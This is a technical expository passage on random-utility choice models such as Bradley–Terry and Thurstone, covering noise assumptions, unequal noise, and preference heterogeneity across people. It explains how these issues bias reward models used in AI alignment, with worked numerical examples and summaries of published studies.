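For two options, Luce's choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel noise yields the rule for any number of options, and in 1965 Luce and Patrick Suppes conjectured that no other reasonable noise distribution does. Yellott proved that the conjecture is false for pairs but true once the data include choices among three options.

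Pairwise choices cannot show that the noise is Gumbel, because they depend only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws is logistic, and it is still logistic if the Gumbel is reversed so that its long tail points down instead of up. Yellott also cites a distribution that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964, which is neither a Gumbel nor a reversed Gumbel but still has logistic differences. Its formula takes up at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

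Adding a third option makes the reversal detectable. Let A have strength 2, and B and C strength 1 each. In pairwise choices, either noise distribution has A beating each of B and C two-thirds of the time, and B and C splitting evenly. When all three are available, A's share is 2/4, or 50%, with ordinary Gumbel noise and 53.3% with reversed Gumbel noise. In the reversed case, A's odds against B rise from 2:1 to about 2.3:1 when C is added, which violates Luce's axiom.

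Yellott's general argument uses the characteristic function, f(t) = E[exp(itε)], which contains complete information about a distribution. For pairs, the data determine only the product f(t)·f(−t), which is the squared magnitude of f. The phase, where the difference between a Gumbel and its reversal lies, is lost. In a choice among three options, the two noise differences ε(B) − ε(A) and ε(C) − ε(A) share a term, and their joint distribution determines

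f(s)·f(t)·f(−s − t)

Suppose another noise distribution, in the same units and with characteristic function g, gives the same product, and let h = g/f. Then h(s)·h(t)·h(−s − t) = 1. Setting s = 0 gives h(−t) = 1/h(t), so h(s)·h(t) = h(s + t). This is a multiplicative version of Cauchy's equation, and its only admissible solutions are h(t) = exp(ibt), which shift the noise by a constant b. A shift common to all options changes no choice, so the two distributions are equivalent here.

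Dividing by f requires that f is never zero. This is true of the Gumbel, so its uniqueness holds. It isn't true of every distribution, and *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) constructs pairs of different noise distributions that no experiment with three options can distinguish. Normal noise can be identified from pairs alone, because a theorem of Harald Cramér shows that if the difference between two independent variables is normal, each variable is normal too. All these results assume independent noise, because noise shared by every option cancels out of the choice.

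Yellott also asked what might have led Thurstone to the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every cup has independent noise, the best of the k coffees has the largest of k draws. The largest of k Gumbel draws is a Gumbel variable shifted up by log k. All three drinks gain the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that no other noise distribution has this property for every k. If the noise were confined to a finite interval, enough copies would make the person choose the drink with the highest utility almost every time.

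Copying only one drink gives a less attractive result. If she likes coffee and tea equally, adding a second identical cup of coffee raises coffee's share from one half to two thirds, because the model treats the noise on the two cups as independent. A developer who trains only on pairs can avoid this problem, since the logistic link for pairs doesn't require her to assume Gumbel noise or predict choices from larger menus.

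### Why near-certain preferences make predictions fragile

In many data sets, two good answers are never compared directly, and the model estimates their relative quality from how often each beats a third. Suppose A and C each beat a poor answer B 99% of the time. Both links predict an even split between A and C. If C instead beats B 98% of the time, a difference of one judgment when each pair has 100, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, and the normal link predicts 61%.

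The same change in the middle of the range is nearly harmless. If A beats B 60% of the time and C beats B 59% of the time, both links predict that A beats C 51% of the time. In general, the sensitivity of the predicted rate for A over C to the observed rate for A over B is

f( u(A) − u(C) ) / f( u(A) − u(B) )

where f is now the density of the noise difference, the slope of F. When A and C are equally good and both beat B 99% of the time, this ratio is about 25 for logistic noise and 15 for normal noise. The denominator is small because the link is almost flat at 99%, so a tiny change in the rate corresponds to a large change in the gap.

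*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, by Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), drew attention to this problem for AI alignment, analysing Bradley–Terry and its extension to rankings. The calculation above shows that the problem is not limited to the logistic link, and that two links can disagree noticeably about a fairly even contest if the evidence for it comes from lopsided contests.

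### When a wrong link is harmless

A wrong link can still give the right ranking. Fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If judges compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins. Under any increasing link, a better option has a higher win rate against every rival, so with enough data it has more total wins.

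This protection disappears when some pairs are missing. Suppose A beats C 95% of the time, B beats D 80% of the time and D beats C 80% of the time, and no other pairs are compared. On the logistic scale, A's odds against C are 19 to 1 and B's are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so A ranks above B. On the normal scale, A is 1.645 above C and B is 2 × 0.842 = 1.683 above C, so B ranks above A.

In a model with a linear index, the true utility gap between two answers is β·x, where x lists the differences between their features and β lists the weights on those differences. If a developer fits weights b using the wrong link, she still recovers β up to scale with enough data, provided the features satisfy a certain condition. Paul Ruud proved this for discrete choice in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended it to regression more generally in 1989.

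The condition is that, among pairs with the same true gap s, the average of x is proportional to s. No constant is needed if the order of the two answers is random, because x then averages zero overall. The condition holds when the features are jointly normal or follow another distribution whose contours are ellipses.

This is enough because, for any candidate weights b, some multiple of β fits at least as well. Among pairs with true gap s, the fitted gap b·x varies, but its average is c·s, where c depends on b and not on s. Choices depend on the features only through s, so the variation of b·x around c·s doesn't help predict who wins. The logistic and normal losses are both convex in the fitted gap, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing b·x by c·s therefore cannot raise the expected loss. The weights cβ give the gap c·s,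 so they fit at least as well as b. Because the loss is strictly convex and no feature is redundant, the best weights must be a multiple of β.

The argument uses the convexity of the fitted loss and doesn't require the true link to have a particular shape. It fails if the noise depends on the features other than through the index, which is a problem of noise that varies between pairs. It also fails if the features don't satisfy the condition. For example, suppose A wins 70% of the time when it is one unit more accurate, and 99% of the time when it is also one unit shorter, and the data contain only these two kinds of pair. If the noise is normal, a unit of brevity is worth 3.4 times as much as a unit of accuracy. A logistic model fits both rates perfectly but puts the ratio at 4.4.

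The theorem does not cover reward models, because they are not linear in fixed features. We can learn more about them from experiments that use a deliberately wrong link function in training.

### Both links in the theory of deep reward models

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies flexible reward models under a general class of known links that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's equal-spread model. It measures regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model scores highest instead of the best one. Its bound on the squared error of the reward is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the range of possible reward gaps. For the logistic link, this curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the choice rate. It is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to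 be chosen and about 0.01 when one is chosen 99% of the time, so allowing gaps that large makes the bound about 25 times larger than if all pairs were nearly even.

Clear preferences nevertheless help with choosing the best response, because a model can misjudge the size of a large gap between two responses and still choose the better one. Luo and colleagues assume that the best response rarely has a win rate close to one half, with a number α between 0 and 1 describing how rarely. Regret is then at most a constant times the mean squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). If that error is 0.001, the power term is 0.1 without the assumption and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

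They also ran simulations with two possible responses to each prompt, 16,384 training comparisons and true utility gaps between −4 and 4. They replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 40% and 60% in a share m of the comparisons, and varied m from 10% to 80%. Regret rose and became more variable as m increased for both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

The corruption in these simulations flattens the average link to (1 − m)·F(gap) + m/2, which still favours the better response for every m below 1. With only two responses and unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model would choose correctly at every noise level in the experiment, so the extra regret comes from having too few comparisons to detect a weaker signal. The simulations don't test what happens when a developer fits a logistic model to normal noise.

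## What happens when some comparisons are noisier than others?

In the 1920s, psychologists built scales for grading handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that this holds only if judges find every specimen equally ambiguous.

His counterexample has three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Judges agree most closely about A and least about C, and the spread of their judgments is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and for C as for B. B's average excellence is higher than A's by the spread for A, and C's is higher than B's by the spread for B. The gap between B and C is therefore one and a half times the gap between A and B. Yet C beats B exactly as often as B beats A, 71% of the time, because the spreads grow by the same factor as the gap.

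Conversely, two options with the same average utility can have different win rates against the same opponent. Suppose B and C are both 2 units better than A on average, but C is harder to judge. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for A and B and 3 for C, then B beats A 92% of the time, while C beats A only 74% of the time.

Thurstone thought that equal spreads were a safe assumption for experiments with lifted weights, where the cylinders all looked alike and careful experimenters kept them at the same temperature. He thought the assumption was unlikely to hold for English compositions, and a chatbot's answers are much more like compositions than like weights.

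Noise whose spread varies between comparisons is called heteroskedastic. The damage it does depends on what the spread varies with and on how freely the fitted utilities can adjust to it.

### Noise that varies by prompt

Judges may agree easily about answers to an arithmetic question and much less about answers to "write something moving". Let q(x) be the noise scale for prompt x. Then

P(A over B) = F( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x) )

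*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses this model with a logistic link. It points out that multiplying the rewards and the noise scale for a prompt by the same factor leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged. Multiplying by 1/q(x) makes the noise scale 1 for every prompt and turns the reward into r(x, y)/q(x). This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so a reward function that can take any values will absorb the differences in noise and fit the data perfectly.

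For example, suppose two responses differ in quality by 1 on both a clear prompt, where the noise scale q is 1, and a vague prompt, where q is 2. The better response wins 73% of the time on the clear prompt and 62% on the vague one. A reward model that assumes constant noise fits both rates by assigning a quality gap of 1 on the clear prompt and 0.5 on the vague one. The same rates would arise if the noise really were constant and the responses to the vague prompt were closer in quality.

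Comparing more responses to the vague prompt doesn't show that its noise scale is different. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, A is chosen over B 62% of the time, B over C 62%, and A over C 73%. The odds still multiply along the chain as Bradley–Terry requires, because dividing every gap by 2 preserves their sums. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the noise scale is the same for every prompt. The data could show only a difference in the shape of the noise, such as the two peaks produced by an instruction with two readings, and only if the prompt had at least three responses.

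The fitted rewards still rank the responses to each prompt correctly and get the ratios of their gaps right, but gaps from different prompts are not comparable. In the notation used for Kallus's theorem, the true reward is a·q(x)·r(x, y) + b(x) instead of a·r(x, y) + b(x), so the unit changes with the prompt. Suppose a developer can pay an expert to rewrite only one of two poor answers. If the fitted gain is 1 on the clear prompt and 0.75 on the vague one, she will choose the clear prompt, although the true gains are 1 and 1.5. The same error affects training methods that weigh reward against distance from a reference policy.

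A reward model built on a language model can absorb noise in this way because it reads the prompt. In Khorasani and colleagues' training data, most prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, so the model must use similar prompts to learn that vague instructions go with small gaps.

### Noise that varies by option

The assumption of constant noise becomes testable when the spread of the noise differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and their noise is normal and independent with spreads of 0.2, 0.2 and 2. C might be an experimental poem that the same reader finds brilliant one day and nonsense the next.

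| Comparison | Utility gap | Spread of the noise difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.28 | 96% |
| B over C | 0.5 | 2.01 | 60% |
| A over C | 1 | 2.01 | 69% |

The better option still wins each comparison more than half the time, as it does whenever the difference between the two options' noise terms has a median of zero. But strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 96% of the time, so no set of utilities with constant noise can produce these rates.

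A developer who fits Bradley–Terry anyway can get the ranking wrong. If judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 165 comparisons, C wins 71 and B wins 64. Because each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores follow the order of total wins. The model therefore ranks C above B and predicts that C beats B 53% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. C ranks higher because its wide spread gives it 31 wins over A, while B gets only 4.

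Noise helps an option against better rivals and hurts it against worse ones, so the fitted rank of an ambiguous option depends on which rivals it is compared with. Suppose we add a poor option D with a utility of −1 and a spread of 0.2. B beats D almost every time, but C beats D only 69% of the time. B now has about 164 wins and C has 140, so the model ranks B above C, even though their utilities and spreads haven't changed.

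### Noise that depends on the pair

The spread of the noise difference can vary from pair to pair even if every option's noise has the same spread, because some pairs are easier to compare than others. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited the statistician L. J. Savage with the example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

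Correlated noise can explain this. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony each have a utility of 0, the bell adds 0.1, and every option has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The child's feelings about bicycles affect how much they value both bicycles almost equally, so let the two bicycles' noise terms have a correlation of 0.999, while the pony's noise is independent. The difference between the bicycles' noise terms then has a standard deviation of 0.045, and the bicycle with the bell wins 99% of the time. When that bicycle is compared with the pony, the noise difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the bicycle wins 53% of the time.

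He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a general class of such models, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

Here d(A, B) measures how different the options are. It must behave like a distance, which includes obeying the triangle inequality, so d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). Thurstone's full law belongs to this class because the standard deviation of a difference obeys the same inequality. Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects also belongs to the class. In his model, a person picks a feature that only one of the options has and chooses that option. The distance is the total weight of the features that the two options do not share.

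The triangle inequality guarantees moderate stochastic transitivity. If u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), then

(u(A) − u(C)) / d(A, C) ≥ ( (u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) ) / ( d(A, B) + d(B, C) )

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios for A against B and for B against C, so it is at least as large as the smaller of them. A therefore beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates. He and Natenzon prove that the converse also holds for a finite set of options. Any choice rates that satisfy moderate transitivity fit the formula for some u, d and F. (Their version of the condition also requires A's rate over C to exceed the smaller rate unless all three are equal, a refinement that finite data can't test.)

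If d need not obey the triangle inequality, only weak transitivity remains. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, weak transitivity allows A to beat C as little as 51% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. He and Natenzon also count the ways of ranking the pairs from most to least lopsided. With three options, moderate transitivity allows two thirds of the rankings that weak transitivity allows. The share falls to less than a quarter with four options and less than one in 17 with five.

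In most experiments, we can't tell whether a lower choice rate comes from a smaller utility gap or from more noise. An experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), which He and Natenzon describe, avoids this problem by asking about area, which can be measured. Prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle of similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, so if the inmates were judging area, the noise was about 2.4 times as wide for the dissimilar shapes under either a normal or a logistic link.

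Without a measurement like area, we can infer much less from choices. The majority choices still give the order of the utilities. If A beats B more often than it beats C, and both A and B beat C at least half the time, then A must be closer to B than to C, as measured by d. But we can't recover the sizes of the utility gaps, because equally spaced utilities always fit. In their proof, He and Natenzon give the options utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal values for options that split evenly, and fit any moderately transitive choice rates by adjusting d. When the noise was constant, adding a fourth option to a set of three could narrow down the size of a gap, but here it can't.

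### Noise that varies with a feature

Many models of choice are less flexible than a large reward model. They give each feature the same weight in every comparison, so differences in noise do more harm.

Suppose the true utility of an answer is x1 + x2, where x1 is its clarity and x2 its accuracy, and every pair of answers in the data differs in only one of these. Judges can see clarity at a glance, but checking accuracy takes work, so the noise scale is 1 when two answers differ in clarity and 2 when they differ in accuracy. An answer with a one-unit advantage then wins 73% of the time if the advantage is in clarity and 62% if it is in accuracy. A logistic model fitted to all the data gives clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5.

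An answer that is 1 unit clearer and 1.5 units less accurate than another has a true utility 0.5 lower, but the fitted model scores it 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 higher. The fitted weight on accuracy is too low because accuracy is harder to judge, not because people care less about it.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the model already fits every choice rate exactly. Pairs that trade clarity against accuracy would reveal it, but adding them doesn't fully correct the weights. Suppose a third of the comparisons are between answers like the two just described, with a noise scale of 2, and the rest are split evenly between one-unit differences in clarity and one-unit differences in accuracy. The fitted weights become 0.87 for clarity and 0.67 for accuracy. The model now ranks this pair correctly, but it still gives a higher score to an answer that is 1 unit clearer and 1.2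 units less accurate than the alternative.

A method that assumes only that the noise has a median of zero would avoid this mistake if the trade-offs vary enough, because the width of the noise doesn't affect which pairs split the judges evenly. The logistic model makes it because it also uses how far each choice rate is from one half, which depends on that width.

*Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985) derives an approximation for the bias that a simple form of heteroskedasticity, or unequal noise, causes in probit estimates. *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* (Sarrias, 2023) cites it for the conclusion that the usual logit and probit estimates are then inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however large the sample is. In ordinary linear regression, unequal noise leaves the estimated weights unbiased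 and distorts only the usual measures of their precision. The difference arises because a choice model measures utility in units of noise, whereas the outcome in a linear regression has its own unit, such as dollars.

### Noise that is unrelated to the features

The bias in the clarity example arises because the noise scale depends on the feature. Suppose instead that judges differ in how noisy their judgments are, and that a developer assigns them to pairs at random. Averaging F(gap/q) over the judges then gives a curve that depends only on the gap and is the same for every pair, so the result is still a single-index model, but with a different link.

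Ginker and Lieberman (2016), in *Robustness of Binary Choice Models to Conditional Heteroscedasticity*, argue that ignoring differences in noise between comparisons multiplies every weight in a logit or probit model by the same factor, which would leave the model's predicted choices unchanged. The factor lies between one over the average noise scale and the average of one over the noise scale. In their simulations with 5,000 observations, the probit estimates of all three weights were about 0.72 times the true values.

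Ginker and Lieberman's theorem doesn't hold as generally as they state it. Their proof finds a factor for each size of utility gap, but the factors can differ. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 per unit and brevity 4, half the judges have a noise scale of 1 and the other half 4, and each pair differs by one unit of just one feature. The more accurate answer wins 65% of the time and the shorter one wins 86%. A logistic model converts these rates into weights of 0.60 and 1.79, which makes brevity about three times as valuable as accuracy instead of four times. These weights are 0.60 and 0.45 times the true ones, and both factors lie within the theorem's bounds. Their simulations used normally distributed features, which meet the condition for a model with the wrong link to recover the relative weights.

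### Differences in noise or differences in taste

Researchers in transport and marketing use a scale parameter, α, that is inversely related to the spread of the noise. If a person has weights v and w, only the products αv and αw can be estimated from their choices. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing two groups that takes this into account. If one group's fitted weights for time and cost are 2 and 1 and the other's are 1 and 0.5, the groups may have the same tastes and differ only in noise. If the second group's weights are 1 and 2, noise alone can't explain the difference.

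Some researchers argued that much of the variation between individuals comes from some consumers choosing more randomly than others. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) built a model that gives each person a random scale as well as random weights, and compared it with simpler models on 10 data sets.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that these models can't separate differences in scale from differences in the weights. A person with a high scale α has large values of both αv and αw, but so does a person who cares a great deal about both time and cost. A model that allows the two weights to be correlated across people therefore already includes differences in scale. If adding a random scale improves the fit, that may be because the product of two random quantities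 has a more flexible distribution than either one.

They illustrate this with 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. They began with a model in which everyone has the same weights for travel time and cost. Letting the scale vary randomly between people raised the log-likelihood by 1,121, a very large improvement for one extra parameter, and lowered the implied value of an hour of travel time from about 38 Danish kroner to about 9. But the second model attributes all variation between people to the scale, so it also treats any differences in taste as differences in noise.

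Hess and Rose then fitted two models with lognormal weights. One let the time and cost weights be correlated across people, and the other kept the weights independent but multiplied both by a shared lognormal scale. Both have five parameters, and their log-likelihoods were −9,326.7 and −9,326.5. The product of lognormal variables is lognormal, so the two models describe the same distribution of choices apart from simulation error. We can't tell from the data whether the people who respond strongly to both time and cost care more about both or choose more consistently.

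Their objection does not apply to models that link the scale to something measured, such as a characteristic of the respondent or the complexity of the task. They put Swait and Louviere's work in this group. Even for these models, they warn that tastes might vary with the same characteristic, so a difference in taste could appear in the model as a difference in noise.

### Experiments with feature-dependent errors

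Researchers usually test whether a learning method is robust to noise by flipping a random share of the preference labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) flipped the same share but chose which labels to flip according to the features of the pair. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or run using a reward model learned from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program judged each comparison, always preferring the movement with the higher true reward, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of its answers. The learning method, RIME, is designed to detect and correct wrong labels.

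The table gives the average final return, a measure of how well the robot performed, when 30% of the labels were wrong:

| Task | Random flips | Flips on similar movements | Flips where predicted rewards are close | Both criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |

At the same error rate, results varied widely depending on which comparisons were wrong, but the direction of the effect differed between robots. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between about 80 and 230, so many of the differences are uncertain. The drop from 473 to 182 for HalfCheetah is among the clearest. Across all eight kinds of targeted error, performance was lower than with random flips in 20 of 24 cases at an error rate of 10%, and in 16 of 24 at 40%.

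Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar movements are often less harmful because such movements earn similar rewards. Flipping every label where the predicted rewards differ by less than a threshold is more extreme than any of the noise considered so far in this section, because the worse movement then wins every time in those pairs. Noise with a median of zero could only bring the choice rate closer to one half, so RIME's difficulties with these flips are weak evidence of how it would handle judges who are merely less consistent on some pairs.

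Trying to filter out errors often didn't give the best results. Li and colleagues also tested three methods that don't explicitly try to detect wrong labels. RIME, which does, was not the best method in 94% of the HalfCheetah cases, 63% of the Walker cases and 56% of the Quadruped cases.

Li and colleagues also replaced the program with vision-language models, which judged images from two other tasks. In CartPole, where the aim is to keep a pole upright, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. The learner still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (returns closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images that looked alike. Two larger models made fewer mistakes, but their learners did worse than learners trained with random errors at the same rates (−158 against −22, and −46 against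 −23). These results come from a single run for each larger model.

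## Is the noise error, or disagreement between people?

Suppose a developer shows 1,000 people the same two answers, A and B, and 700 choose A. The people may all be alike, each choosing A 70% of the time, in which case the idiosyncratic noise is each person's wavering. Or 700 of them may always prefer A while the other 300 always prefer B. The noise is then preference heterogeneity, which means systematic differences in what people value.

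Thurstone's equation covers both cases. When people are alike but waver in their choices, the utility gap describes each of them, but when people disagree with each other, it is at best an average and may not describe anyone.

With one judgment per person, the data are the same in both cases. Having each person judge the same pair twice would distinguish them. If a person's two judgments are independent, the people who waver contradict themselves 42% of the time, while the people who disagree with each other but have fixed preferences never do.

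### Mixed logit

Most real populations combine wavering and disagreement. The mixed logit model represents this by giving each person their own weights β on the features of an answer. If x lists the differences in features between A and B, a person with weights β chooses A with probability F(β·x), where F is the logistic function. Someone who doesn't know which person is judging sees the average over the population:

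P(A over B) = E[ F(β·x) ]

Economists usually assume that β follows a normal distribution, or a lognormal one for features that everybody dislikes, such as cost. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes, given a suitable choice of features and distribution.

Averaging over people generally breaks the single-index form. Suppose half the population gains 4 from each extra unit of humour in an answer, and the other half loses 2. The average gain is 1 per unit. Let A have two units of humour, B one and C none. Everybody follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, yet the pooled choice rates are

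| Comparison | Humour lovers | Everyone else | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| B over C | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| A over C | 99.97% | 2% | 51% |

A beats C less often than it beats B. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, so no set of utilities with constant noise can reproduce these rates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several such models.

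Pooling people with different weights again makes the noise unequal across pairs. A person's gap differs from the gap under the average weights by (β − average β)·x, which grows with the difference between the answers. Pooling would preserve the single-index form if these deviations had the same distribution for every pair, as in Kallus's model, where they are independent of the prompt and the responses. But then people would disagree as much about two paraphrases of one paragraph as about two completely different answers.

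### A small gain for most people against a large loss for a few

Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two options. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which a majority slightly prefers a new option to the status quo and a minority strongly dislikes it. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from the option and 30% lose 3. The average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so people are worse off on average with the option. It wins

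0.7 × F(1) + 0.3 × F(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

or about 53% of comparisons. A pooled Bradley–Terry model therefore gives it a score of 0.10 and ranks it above the status quo. That score would be correct if everyone were alike, with a gain of 0.10 and a lot of wavering.

If the minority loses 3, the pooled model gets the ranking wrong whenever the majority's share is between about 66% and 75%. Increasing the loss barely changes the choice rate, because the minority already rejects the option 95% of the time. If the minority lost 30 instead, the average utility would fall to −8.3, but the option would still win 51% of comparisons.

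### How a pooled fit weights people

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how much each person influences the fitted weights when the feature differences x are normally distributed. Let x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, with no redundant features. The weights b that minimize the logistic loss satisfy

E[ F(b·x) x ] = E[ F(β·x) x ]

where the average on the right is over people as well as pairs. Stein's lemma says that E[g(x) x] = Σ E[∇g(x)] for normal x and any well-behaved function g. The gradient of F(b·x) is F′(b·x) b, so applying the lemma to both sides gives

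Σ E[ F′(b·x) ] b = Σ E[ w(β) β ], with w(β) = the average of F′(β·x) over pairs

Cancelling Σ shows that b is proportional to E[w(β) β], a weighted average of people's weights. For the logistic link, F′ is again P(1 − P), where P is now the person's probability of choosing A. This is about a fifth as large at P = 0.95 as at P = 0.5, so the pooled fit gives less weight to people with firm preferences.

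For example, suppose answers differ in accuracy and brevity, and the differences are independent with variance 1. Half the people care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the other half care only about brevity, with a weight of 5. On average, a unit of brevity is worth five times as much as a unit of accuracy. But w is about 0.207 for the first half and 0.075 for the second, so the ratio in the pooled model is (5 × 0.075)/0.207, or about 1.8.

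The influence of people with extremely strong preferences levels off, though Aouad and colleagues state that it vanishes in the limit. When β is large, w(β) falls in inverse proportion to the size of β, so the product w(β)β approaches a fixed length. People with firm preferences therefore all have about the same influence, much as if each had one vote. If the second half cared a thousand times as much about brevity, the fitted ratio would rise to about 1.9 and no further.

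A wrong link function doesn't distort the relative weights when features are normally distributed and choices depend on a single linear index. That result doesn't apply here, because pooled choices depend on accuracy and brevity separately, not just on their average value to the population.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that recovers the average weights, up to scale, if people's differences are symmetric. Let t be the average utility gap between A and B, and let δ be one person's deviation from it. Symmetry means that δ and −δ have the same distribution, so for everyone who likes A more than average by some amount, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. The pooled choice rate is

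g(t) = E[ F(t + δ) ]

This increases with t because F is increasing. When t = 0, F(δ) and F(−δ) have the same average by symmetry, and since F(−δ) = 1 − F(δ), that average is 1/2. A therefore wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher.

The sign estimator chooses the utility function whose predicted winners agree with the recorded choices as often as possible. It ignores the size of the predicted gap in utility. For linear utilities, its objective is the same as that of Manski's maximum score estimator. In the accuracy and brevity example it gives the correct ratio of 5, because two groups of equal size always lie symmetrically around their average. When A is 5 units more accurate and B is 1 unit briefer, A and B have equal average utilities. The first half prefers A by 5 and the second prefers B by 5, so the vote is even.

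With n comparisons, the error in the direction of the estimated weights shrinks as n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Most standard estimators need only four times as much. But methods that estimate the whole distribution of β converge much more slowly as the number of features grows, while the exponent here does not change. Maximizing agreement exactly is computationally intractable in general, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace the sign of the gap with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

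The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one to the other. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each persona, simulated choices from these functions, and treated their average as the true utility function.

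| | Pooled logistic fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs on which the estimate picks the wrong winner | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Angle, with 12 times the variance between personas | 74.4° | 49.7° |
| Wrong winners, with 12 times the variance | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The researchers didn't impose symmetry on the personas, so the improvement doesn't depend on exact symmetry. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a separate model to each, even though that method uses the identity of each judge. But a language model produced the preferences, and the simulated wavering was logistic by construction. An angle of 42° is also a large error, since 90° would mean the estimate was unrelated to the truth.

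### When symmetry fails

The sign estimator gets the two-group example wrong. 70% of people deviate from the average of −0.2 by +1.2 and 30% by −2.8, so the deviations are not symmetric. The option wins 53% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled logistic model does. With only one pair of options, both methods choose the majority's favourite. The sign estimator can improve on the pooled fit only by combining many pairs.

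Symmetry therefore rules out the case where a minority has much more at stake, which is what makes average utility differ from majority opinion. The condition holds for normally distributed weights but not for lognormal ones, so common economic models can violate it.

It is also not enough for people's opinions of each option to be symmetric when taken separately, which is how Aouad and colleagues write the condition. The proof needs the deviations of the gap to be symmetric. Consider three groups of equal size:

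| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every option has an average utility of 0, and its utilities are distributed symmetrically around 0. But A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 53% of the time. If B were worth 0.05 more to everyone, its average utility would be higher than A's, but it would still lose to A 52% of the time. With linear utilities, this cannot happen if the whole vector β is distributed symmetrically around its average.

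### Reward models and the Borda count

When judges compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people with different preferences therefore ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

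The reason is again that the fit matches predicted wins to actual wins. If the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution D, the best-fitting scores r satisfy, for every response y,

average of F( r(y) − r(y′) ) over y′ = average of P(y over y′) over y′

where y′ is a draw from D. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every y, so a higher Borda count means a higher score.

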